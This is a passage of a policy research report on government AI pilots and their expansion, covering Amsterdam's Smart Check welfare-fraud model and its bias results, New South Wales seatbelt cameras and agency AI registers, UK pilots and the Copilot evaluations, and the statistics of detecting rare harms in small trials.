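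The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as information such as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

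The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Staff had judged which of those cases were "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective. Cases with that label were also far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants, making up more than half of the data, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

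### Choosing a definition of fairness

The city had to decide what equal treatment meant. The table applies the first model's published rates to 1,000 applicants with Dutch nationality and 1,000 without it.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of sound applications that the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

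The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on that measure, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the one in the third row, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rate of errors differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another, so choosing a measure is partly a political decision.

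The team first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies seldom do before introducing a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

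To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. The team did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and the circumstances common among non-Western applicants.

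The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened that gap.

### The bias changes direction

The live pilot, in which flags had real consequences, covered nearly 1,600 applications between April and August 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. Under the procedure described in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one investigator checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

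The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Both gaps had gone the other way in the first test.

The model flagged too many applicants because its threshold, which was based on training data full of problem cases, was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports did not find a definite cause. The correction had balanced the model's errors on past applications, but this did not guarantee the same balance among the people who applied in 2023.

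Chance may also have played a part. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women, which is 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would appear in about one trial in nine even if the model treated both groups alike. The city therefore had good reason to doubt that the model was fair, but weaker evidence that it was consistently biased against women.

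It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, which would have made a direct comparison impossible. The procedure in the register fits the second account better, since its first human check comes after the model flags an application.

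### Who stopped Smart Check

Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of the city's social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

The officials running the project worked in his area of responsibility, so he was not an outside reviewer. But he had to defend the project to elected councillors, in a country where a similar scandal had recently brought down the government. He also had the pilot's bad results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In Robodebt, by contrast, staff left the pilot's results out of a written brief to the head of the department.

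De Koning and others wanted to continue testing for about 12 months. This was scientifically reasonable, because 1,600 applications were too few to settle the question. But a longer trial with real consequences would have sent more people to investigators based on a model that had shown no clear benefit.

The groups that examined Smart Check before the pilot had less influence on the final decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved of the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. It persuaded the city to drop age and some other information from the model. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The committee could only advise,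 and the city went ahead. City councillors first heard of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

Amsterdam's mayor and aldermen later agreed that high-risk algorithms would come to them for approval, in a letter to the local audit office titled *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, October 2023). The letter does not mention Smart Check, but such a rule would have required them to decide on the model before anyone used it on real applicants.

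The public register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. The entry still includes the claims made before the pilot that the model selects cases better than staff and treats most groups more equally, but omits the results that contradicted them.

### Whether Amsterdam should have built the model

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the city should never have used such a model on real people. He argued that correcting a model for one group leaves other biases in place. A model that treats migrants fairly overall may still discriminate against migrant women, and one corrected for migrant women may still discriminate against those in certain neighbourhoods. He also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

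The results support his first argument, because correcting for nationality widened the gap for parents. They do not settle his second argument, which depends on what a government is allowed to do and would apply even to an accurate model.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

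Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, has a different objection. He points out that by stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers whose selections it had also found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the investigation appeared. Berkers's argument is a good reason to correct the caseworkers' errors, but it doesn't justify keeping a model that was no better at the job.

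Even a careful advance check has limits. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic discrimination, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. But it can happen in a trial where the model's choices don't affect anyone's benefits. Amsterdam could have let the corrected model score new applications in the background while caseworkers continued to make the selections. Experts could then have reviewed a sample of both sets of choices, as they had with the older applications. This would probably have exposed the same problems without letting the model decide whom to send to investigators.

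### Seatbelt cameras in New South Wales

In July 2024 the state's transport agency, Transport for NSW, began enforcing seatbelt rules with the roadside cameras it already used to catch drivers on mobile phones. AI supplied by a private company checks the photographs for missing or incorrectly worn seatbelts. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) presents the project as an example of building in safeguards from the start.

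Transport for NSW sent the project to the state's AI Review Committee, which advises on high-risk uses, and was among the first agencies to do so. It worked with the Privacy Commissioner and put privacy requirements into the supplier's contract. It also identified the legal changes it needed, and Parliament passed them in 2023, before enforcement began.

The system has safeguards of all three kinds:

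- **Containment.** The AI only filters photographs and cannot issue a fine. The system promptly and permanently deletes images that show no offence, and no human ever sees most images.
- **Access control.** Only authorised and trained staff can open the remaining images. The system crops them to the part that shows the possible offence and pixelates identifying details.
- **Accountability record.** At least three people review each possible offence, and trained officers at Revenue NSW, the state's revenue agency, make the final decision. Drivers receive instructions for requesting a review and can take the case to court.

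The system can scan more than 100 million trips. If the AI wrongly flagged one trip in 1,000, reviewers would have to reject 100,000 images. Suppose each of the three reviewers misses 5% of these mistakes. About 12 innocent drivers would be fined if the reviewers judged independently, but 5,000 would be if the second and third simply followed the first. The safeguard therefore depends on independent judgement, and the Audit Office of NSW does not examine whether reviewers exercise it. It also gives no error rate for the AI or the reviewers.

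The evidence of benefit is also limited. In modelling for Transport for NSW, the Monash University Accident Research Centre estimated that the programme would prevent 17 to 26 deaths and 41 to 62 serious injuries over five years. Early data suggest that more people are wearing seatbelts properly, but this does not yet show how many lives the cameras have saved.

### Who could have stopped the cameras

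As the audit office describes the AI Review Committee's role, the committee could advise against the cameras but could not forbid them. The audit office does not report what evidence the committee saw or whether it asked for changes.

Revenue NSW can reject a fine in an individual case but does not decide whether the programme continues. Parliament had more power because it could have refused to change the law, and it does not answer to Transport for NSW. Once the law had changed, the transport agency itself was best placed to suspend the cameras, so the strongest independent check came before the launch.

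Two neighbouring states prepared differently for similar cameras. Queensland has used them since July 2021, and people reviewed the AI's selections before the state issued 114,000 fines in 2024, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Yet the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the transport department had still not carried out a dedicated ethical risk assessment of the programme. The state's AI ethics framework dates only from September 2024, which explains part of the delay. Queensland already had controls for accuracy, privacy and fairness, but it lacked a full assessment.

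Victoria launched its AI road cameras in 2023. Smy reports in *Victoria’s AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that the state's auditors could not determine whether the cameras had improved road safety, and that they found poor records and privacy breaches in the storage of images.

### The AI missing from agency registers

The seatbelt project was unusual for AI in New South Wales. The Audit Office of NSW examined ten agencies with high AI use or a lot to gain from it. All ten had a register of their AI, but only six tried to record every use. The other four listed only AI that had gone through the state's assessment process, so their registers omitted any tool that had not been assessed, which is the kind an auditor would most want to find.

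The auditors also looked at 15 AI projects at these agencies, 13 of which had gone through the state's assessment. The other two had started before it existed, and their agencies had not assessed them since, although current guidance calls for assessment throughout a system's life. Four projects had no cyber risk assessment.

Only five of the ten agencies had their own AI policy. Five had considered the particular risks of AI in their risk management, and just one had done so in its purchasing. Most did not track the total cost of their AI.

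The state replaced its AI ethics policy with new operating rules in July 2026, and its Office of AI expects these to reduce some of the weaknesses. The auditors want agencies to complete all required assessments by 30 June 2027, but the four agencies with partial registers will first have to find the tools they left out.

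## United Kingdom pilots that were closed or did not spread

Unlike most of the systems described so far, many AI pilots in the United Kingdom never reached a large number of people, and in 2026 a minister closed several that he called successful. These pilots are the strongest evidence against the idea that success leads to hasty expansion.

### How far British pilots got

The National Audit Office surveyed 89 government bodies in autumn 2023, and 87 replied. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses, and 70% were piloting or planning it, with a median of four uses each.

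The gap between the two figures does not show the share of pilots that failed. The survey is three years old, and a body that was planning a pilot in 2023 may have deployed the tool a year later. The two groups also overlap, since 29 of the 32 bodies that had deployed AI were piloting or planning more.

The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) still found "little evidence of successful adoption at scale". The committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, also found that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had no systematic way to collect and share lessons from pilots.

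The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme supported a group of AI projects across government, tested them in live services and looked for what stopped them from growing. In June 2026, the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* reported that departments could run pilots well but that expanding them was "slow and resource intensive". Departments had also repeated each other's work. The government will now support fewer, larger projects, such as a national AI tutoring programme.

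The organisers did not publish how many Exemplars had spread, stalled or closed, but some clearly grew. Probation staff have used AI to summarise more than 150,000 meetings. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026) reports that AI also supports one in three chest X-rays in England and is in everyday use across 64 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services. "Pilotitis" is a common name in Britain for a growing number of pilots that never spread.

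### The pilots that closed in 2026

DSIT had launched a set of AI tools called Humphrey in January 2025. In spring 2026 Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told a parliamentary committee that the department had closed four of its internal pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026):

- Redbox, which summarised policy documents and helped officials prepare briefings.
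- Parlex, which searched and analysed decades of parliamentary debates.
- Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice.
- Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists.

Murray wrote that the pilots "successfully showed how AI can improve workplace efficiency". He said they were closed because newer, widely available products had overtaken several of the tools, and because the department wanted its specialists to work on problems in areas such as social housing and education. The department called replacing outdated systems its "most urgent task". Two other tools continued: Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations.

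The closures show that a minister can call a pilot a success and still end it. They are weaker evidence that the use of AI failed to spread. An official who used Redbox to summarise a paper can do the same with a commercial chatbot, so this use may have grown after the pilot closed.

Neither of Murray's reasons concerned a missing safeguard, and he also moved effort away from safeguards. DSIT stopped developing its data and AI ethics framework separately and made it part of a planned national data library, because it was "prioritising the practical use of data". The existing guidance stayed online, and the department continued to extend its mandatory standard for publishing information about algorithms.

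### What holds pilots back

The National Audit Office asked the 87 bodies whether they saw various things as barriers to using AI. The last column groups the answers into practical obstacles and worries about harm or liability.

| Barrier | Bodies that agreed | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills | 70% | Practical |
| Lack of funding | 70% | Practical |
| Unclear legal liability | 67% | Risk |
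| Lack of good data | 62% | Practical |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output | 57% | Risk |
| Breaches of privacy or security | 56% | Risk |
| Inadequate digital infrastructure | 40% | Practical |
| Difficulty buying AI | 31% | Practical |
| Lack of demand from senior leaders | 15% | Practical |

Old IT systems often matter more when a pilot expands than during the pilot itself. If a benefits office keeps its claimants' files in a 30-year-old database, someone can export a few thousand files by hand each week for a trial with 50 staff. Giving an AI assistant to 20,000 staff requires a live connection, which the old database may not support. The Public Accounts Committee reported that DSIT estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 riskiest still had no funding for repairs. Departments had too often spent money meant for repairs on something else.

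The shortage of specialists is an equally basic problem. In 2024 the civil service failed to fill about half of the digital and data jobs it advertised, and it paid technical architects about £30,000 a year less than private companies. The shortage also affects safeguards, because the people who could connect an assistant to an old database are often the ones who would limit what the assistant can read.

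Progress on these obstacles has been slow. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) shows that DSIT postponed two of its commitments on old systems from January to autumn 2026. One was to measure what the systems cost, and the other was to track whether departments spent repair money as intended.

### How often a safeguard is the reason

No one has published a count of the pilots that stopped because a safeguard was missing. In the survey, the three risk-related barriers come close behind skills and funding. That ranking does not show that caution holds back a great deal of AI, because a manager can agree that inaccurate output is a barrier and still deploy the tool.

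The National Audit Office found that only 15 of the 32 government bodies that had deployed AI had a process for managing risk and quality that covered it. Twelve more were planning one, two had no plans and three gave another answer, so at least 14 had put AI into use before they had a process for its risks. Fifteen of the 32 kept no register of their live AI, and 12 never followed the government's transparency standard, which was still voluntary. However, 24 always or usually had a named person responsible for each use.

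The central controls could not have held these bodies back either. Departments needed approval for major digital spending, but the National Audit Office said in 2024 that this process gave no assurance that anyone had dealt with AI's risks.

The Exemplars account supports the same conclusion, listing the obstacles as difficulty in showing value early, procurement problems, and data that was not ready. The last two may include some work on safeguards, since a department can spend months agreeing who may use a set of records. But in the available evidence, officials rarely cite a missing safeguard as the reason a pilot stalled, and many tools went ahead without one.

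### Two trials of the same assistant

A pilot can also stall or spread because of how its organisers measure it. Two official evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, had very different headline findings.

The first covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes its method and results. Towards the end, the organisers asked users how much time Copilot saved them each day. Users chose from several ranges, the lowest being less than five minutes and the highest more than an hour. The organisers took the middle of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day.

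Only 7,115 people answered, or 36% of those with a licence, and they were probably keener than the rest. Of those who answered, 2% had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of all licence holders did not open it in a typical month. If everyone who did not answer had saved nothing, the average saving would be about nine minutes. That assumption is too harsh, because many of them did use Copilot, but it shows how much the result depends on who replied. The organisers also could not establish what people did with the time they saved.

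The UK government said the result was equivalent to giving a working year back to each of 1,130 people. That figure matches a saving of 13 days for each of the 20,000 licence holders, assuming 230 working days a year. The government therefore seems to have applied the average saving to people who never answered.

The second evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), studied part of the same trial, since the department was one of the 12 organisations. The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and most of the rest to randomly chosen staff. For a week in November, participants kept a diary of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators could use 300 diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

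The evaluators then corrected the savings by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if someone discarded Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. For example, if an official spends 20 minutes making an image for a slide and thinks it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, the raw saving is 30 minutes. If she would not have made an image without Copilot, the corrected result is a loss of 20 minutes. Counting new tasks this way undervalues those that were worth doing, but it avoids crediting the tool with savings on work that nobody needed.

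The evaluators also watched a few people do set tasks with and without Copilot, and a second analyst marked the results without knowing which involved Copilot. They interviewed six colleagues who had no licence.

| What someone could measure | Result | Verdict on the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved a day, estimated by users across government | 26 minutes | Success |
| Satisfaction at Business and Trade | 72% satisfied | Success |
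| Diary savings before the corrections | About 55 minutes a day | Great success |
| Diary savings after the corrections | About 25 minutes a day | Success |
| Time to make slides in the observed task | 11 minutes with Copilot, 19 without | Success |
| Accuracy of those slides, out of 5 | 1.5 with Copilot, 5 without | Failure |
| Higher productivity | No robust evidence | Unproven |

The two daily diary figures come from multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times staff recorded it, then dividing by 300 people and five days. After the corrections, the department's diary figures are close to those from the cross-government survey. The headlines differ because Business and Trade also asked whether the saved time had led to more or better work. The department found no robust evidence that it had, and the colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement.

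This negative result is weak. The department said that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it. Some participants said they spent the time saved on policy work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. The observed tasks involved only 11 people, and Copilot users did better at summarising reports, taking about 13 minutes instead of 42 and scoring higher for accuracy.

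A third evaluation, by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), had a better comparison. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without Copilot, and used statistical methods to compare them. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this figure more credible, but it still relies on people's own reports. The trial also focused on central office staff, so it provides little evidence about whether benefit claims would move faster.

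The time and satisfaction figures do not measure whether Copilot was safe to expand. Copilot can find any document its user is allowed to open, so if an office has mistakenly given all its staff access to a folder of disciplinary records, Copilot makes those records much easier to find. The organisers of the cross-government trial warned of this problem but did not report how often it occurred.

The Business and Trade evaluators looked at how well staff understood the rules. Some users had not read the security guidance, and some confused Copilot with a separate chatbot, Copilot Chat. Others were so unsure of the rules that they used Copilot less than they could have. Clearer rules might have made the tool safer and increased its use. In their diaries, 22% of respondents said they had noticed Copilot present false information as fact. The 43% who had not noticed any may have had better results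 or checked less carefully.

### From 30,000 NHS staff to half a million

Copilot did spread after its pilot with 30,000 NHS staff. In June 2026 NHS England began deploying it to 505,000, according to Hale (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools to over half a million NHS*. This news came about a month after reports that DSIT had closed Redbox and the other pilots, so the government was ending its own small tools while expanding a commercial one.

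This sequence fits the idea that a successful pilot encourages expansion. Whether the expansion was hasty depends partly on work that a time survey does not cover, such as correcting old file permissions in each organisation before its staff get Copilot.

### The case for moving faster

Several groups argue that Britain's bigger problem is delay. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, presents a paper that the think tank Re:State produced with support from the consulting firm Accenture. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Reimagined State* makes a similar case for health care, arguing that AI could cut waiting times and help staff decide faster which patients are most urgent. The FDA, a civil servants' union, also calls for better technology, proper training and less bureaucracy in *Back civil servants to ‘rewire Whitehall’, report urges*.

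They argue that delay causes harm that no incident report records. If a tool would help a hospital read urgent scans a day sooner, each month without it leaves that month's patients waiting an extra day. Nobody investigates that wait as a failure of the tool, because the tool was not in use. An official may face an inquiry for approving a faulty system, but probably not for shelving a good one.

The strongest evidence is for staff turning to unapproved tools. In a Re:State survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30% said they used AI at work. Of those, 59% (about 18% of all respondents) at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. Hill adds that the first chief AI officer at HMRC, the tax authority, admitted he could not track what his department was using. A slow official rollout can therefore leave an agency with more AI and fewer safeguards than it realises. As in Ontario,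 though, offering an approved tool solves only part of the problem.

The evidence on waiting lists is weaker. The Government Digital Service says that the NHS diagnostic tools have supported millions of scans and helped to reduce turnaround times, but it doesn't say by how much. Reading scans faster also shortens the total wait only if reading is what delays treatment. A patient who gets a result two days sooner may still wait six months for surgery.

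The Copilot trials are the main evidence on paperwork backlogs, and they do not show that any queue became shorter. Hill accepts part of this problem, warning that if departments simply give everyone a chatbot, staff may work a little less hard on the same workload and the organisation will gain nothing.

He also blames purchasing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were missing from four of the main frameworks through which British departments buy technology, and some commercial teams did not know whether they could buy the models through an existing cloud contract. He contrasts this with the $1 licences in the United States. DSIT replies that one of those frameworks now includes 598 suppliers, but that doesn't help a department that wants a product from a company outside it.

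Hill may be right that the way a department introduces a tool matters a great deal, but the three Copilot results Hill draws on are poor evidence for it. The departments asked different questions, and where Business and Trade measured the same thing as the cross-government survey, it got nearly the same result.

### Slow in one office and hasty in another

A government can expand a dangerous system too quickly even if most pilots stall. Funding, old databases and purchasing rules stop tools that are expensive or awkward to install, regardless of how much harm those tools could do. Parlex closed, although a mistake in it might only have embarrassed an official who misquoted a debate. A general chatbot inside software that a department already owns needs no new tender, no link to an old database and hardly any specialist time. Staff can have it within days, whether they use it to tidy up an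 email or to summarise evidence about a child at risk.

In the United States, most federal AI uses with a listed stage had not got past the pilot, yet immigration agents were already using Mobile Fortify before its safeguards were complete. The British evidence is less direct. At least 14 bodies deployed AI without a process for dealing with its risks while most pilots had not spread, but the National Audit Office did not report how dangerous those systems were.

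The case for speed is therefore strongest for tools whose errors do little harm and are easy to correct. A department that takes a year to buy software for searching parliamentary debates gains almost no safety from the delay. For a tool that helps decide who gets a benefit or an urgent scan, delay also does harm, but so does a fault that affects thousands of people.

Removing the practical obstacles can also remove a chance to examine a tool, as the $1 licences did. Hill proposes that technical teams inside departments receive central funding in stages as they show results. If teams only have to show minutes saved, they could receive all their funding without anyone checking who can open which files.

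## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares 14 cases. Where officials never recorded why a system expanded, it gives the most likely reason.

| Case | Pilot, and what it measured | What drove expansion | Missing safeguard | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa, the US drug regulator's assistant | Yes: time saved, as one official described it | Order from the commissioner | A known error rate and rules that reached all staff | The commissioner |
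| Mobile Fortify, the US immigration app | None known | Pressure from above for deportations | Finished impact assessment, monitoring and appeals | The immigration agency or its parent department |
| AI at the US Agriculture Department | None known | Easy availability | Security authorization for 73 of 82 uses | Security officials, if offices had asked them |
| Chat tools at Veterans Affairs | None that leaders cited | Easy availability and a wish for fast access | A way to trace errors that could harm patients | The department's leaders |
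| GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal | None known | Pressure from above and easy availability | Not audited, but the office for responsible use was short of staff | The defence secretary |
| One-dollar licences for US agencies | Optional | Price | Standard AI contract terms, which came 14 months later | Each agency's head |
| Ontario's AI scribes | Yes: time saved, satisfaction and, roughly, accuracy | Trial success, though officials had already planned for wider use | A minimum score for accuracy, and proof of security | Supply Ontario |
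| Robodebt, Australia | Yes: how many people responded | Planned savings | Legal authority and a check on each debt | Cabinet or the department's head |
| Phoenix, Canada | Cancelled | Planned savings | A tested emergency plan, access controls and a record of the decision | The deputy minister |
| Universal Credit, UK | Yes: how claims worked in practice | The original timetable, until the reset | Automated security and fraud checks | The Treasury and the Cabinet Office, which intervened |
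| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Yes: accuracy and bias | Did not expand | Evidence of fair treatment | The responsible politician, who stopped it |
| Seatbelt cameras, New South Wales | None reported | Road safety policy | No major gap found, but no published error rate | Parliament, before the launch |
| Redbox and three other UK tools | Yes: efficiency | Did not expand | None cited | The minister, who closed them |
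| Copilot in the NHS | Yes: staff time | Probably trial success | Unknown | NHS England |

### Where success drove expansion

Seven of the 14 systems that outgrew their safeguards had no known pilot, or had one that managers cancelled or could skip. This suggests that successful pilots are not the usual cause of hasty expansion.

The success of the pilots plausibly drove scaling in two cases, Ontario's AI scribes and Copilot in the NHS. It doesn't explain Ontario's missing safeguards, because evaluators found the errors before the purchase and the products still qualified under the scoring rules. For the NHS, no public evidence shows whether a safeguard was missing.

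With Elsa and Robodebt, success mainly served to justify expansion. The drug regulator's commissioner had resolved to use AI from his first day, and Australia's Cabinet had approved Robodebt before its pilot began. Officials then cited good results when they launched Elsa and when they proposed extending Robodebt. Those results may still have mattered, because either expansion would have been harder to defend if its pilot had publicly failed.

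Research on government letters and emails also suggests that success has a modest effect on adoption. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues followed up 73 randomised trials that US city departments had run between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested whether a new or reworded message led more people to take up what the city offered. In 2021 the researchers asked the departments whether they had used any of the tested messages since.

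The departments had adopted messages from 27% of the trials, including 30% (10 of 33) of those with a clearly positive result and 25% (10 of 40) of the rest. The 118 experts the researchers surveyed had expected a positive result to affect adoption much more. But 73 trials are too few to rule out a true difference as large as about 25 percentage points.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the letter. Departments adopted changes from 67% of the trials that reworded an existing message, but from only 12% of those that created a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia, because a change to an existing letter carries over into the next mailing. Similar inertia may have helped Copilot, which came inside programs staff already used.

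Other studies find that many successful trials are not adopted at scale. Linos, in a paper for the US National Academies, cites a count in which fewer than a third of 41 trials funded by the US aid agency led to adoption at scale. Sanders and Hirneis (2025), in *Turning research evidence into real-world impact is nobody's job*, note that even cheap interventions that work often fail to spread. But these findings don't transfer directly to AI. A reworded letter, for example, has no supplier pressing for more sales and needs few safeguards.

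### Tools that staff can adopt in minutes

In several cases, AI use spread because the tools were easy to get, not because a pilot had succeeded. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, point out that an employee can adopt an AI tool in minutes, while rules for it take months or years. They add that IT, security, legal and purchasing offices each have their own responsibilities, and that front-line staff's everyday use of AI can fall outside all of them.

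Their account draws on existing literature, and they have yet to test it on new data. It fits Agriculture, where offices ran AI without asking for authorization, and Veterans Affairs, where the officials who introduced the chat tools had not coordinated with the patient safety centre.

British councils show that an AI tool can spread before anyone decides to pilot it. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who worked on or with public sector AI. Several said that council staff secretly used public chatbots, sometimes with confidential case notes, and one reported more than a thousand users a month visiting ChatGPT from a council's network. At the time, national policy was for public bodies to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI. The interviews are too few to show how common secret use is.

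Robodebt, Phoenix and Smart Check took a long time to build, and senior people had many chances to examine them, so availability does not explain these cases.

### Benefits appear early and rare harms late

A small trial can measure a common benefit well and still miss a rare harm. Suppose the assistant in the hypothetical benefits office saves an average of ten minutes per letter, and this typically varies by about ten minutes from one letter to the next. After 50 letters, which the office's 50 pilot users write in roughly an hour, the office would know the average saving to within about three minutes.

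Serious errors take much longer to measure. If they occur at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is about 5%. So 300 cases without a serious error cannot rule out a true rate of up to about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The general shortcut, which works for more than about 30 cases, is to divide three by the number of cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations.

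| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Errors at that rate in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000, the benefits office would need to check 30,000 letters and find no serious error. Its pilot users would write that many in 60 working days, but its quality team, which reads 100 letters a day, would need 300 days to check them.

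The calculation assumes that checkers notice every error. If they catch only half the serious ones, the highest plausible rate after 300 clean cases rises to about 2%. This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. For the same reason, the lack of reported AI incidents at Veterans Affairs is weak evidence of safety. The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the ones already checked, so an update to the model can make an earlier clean run much less informative.

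Elsa fits this explanation because the regulator published impressive time savings but no error rate. Universal Credit fits too, because its trial passed its target for online claims while staff checked for fraud by hand.

But in several of the worst cases the harm was common, and officials had evidence of it. In 2014 the department's own analysis had cast doubt on Robodebt's averaging, and Ontario's evaluators needed only two recordings to find serious errors. A larger trial would have added little in either case. Smart Check's pilot had fewer than 1,600 applications, but it produced useful evidence because the city had set out to measure bias.

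### Keen users and close support

Omar Al-Ubaydli and John List, both economists, explain in Issues in Science and Technology's *Will It Scale?* (2024) why programmes often work less well after they expand. They give five causes, all of which could affect the benefits office:

- The good result was a fluke. If 20 offices each try a useless tool, and each has a 5% chance of a good result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a success to announce.
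- The trial's users were unusual, as volunteers often are.
- The setting was unusual, because the organisers gave close support.
- Expansion affects people outside the trial. Faster letters from 50 staff hardly change the appeals team's workload, but faster letters from every office could overwhelm it.
- Costs rise. Reading one letter in five takes one quality team during the pilot and 400 such teams in wide use.

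A smart thermostat failed in this way. Engineers expected it to save a lot of energy, but most customers undid the energy-saving settings. Al-Ubaydli and List argue that the engineers should have tested the settings people would choose as well as the ideal ones.

Part of the apparent loss comes from which trials people hear about. In *RCTs to scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared trials in academic journals with trials by two teams that test small changes to government messages. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the government trials. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Governments may create the same illusion if they announce only their best pilots.

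The British Copilot trials support the point about users, because volunteers held most of the licences at the Department for Business and Trade. Universal Credit's trial began with some of the simplest claims, and Smart Check's threshold worked better on its training data than on ordinary applicants.

Robodebt's pilot is an exception to this pattern because its high rate of non-response was a useful warning about the full scheme. Ontario's is partly an exception because its organisers chose clinicians who resembled the wider workforce, although all of them had expressed interest.

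Loss of effect mostly means smaller benefits, and an assistant that saves less time than expected isn't more dangerous for that reason. But safeguards weaken when the pilot's organisers leave, because their close attention had been catching errors.

### Pilots meant to demonstrate a policy

Officials may run a pilot without intending to find out whether the policy works. *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) identifies four purposes of pilots in a study of three health and social care programmes in England, based on 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. An experiment tests whether a policy works. Early implementation starts a national rollout in a few places. A demonstration uses capable sites to show others how to carry out the policy. A learning pilot works out how to run an unfinished policy.

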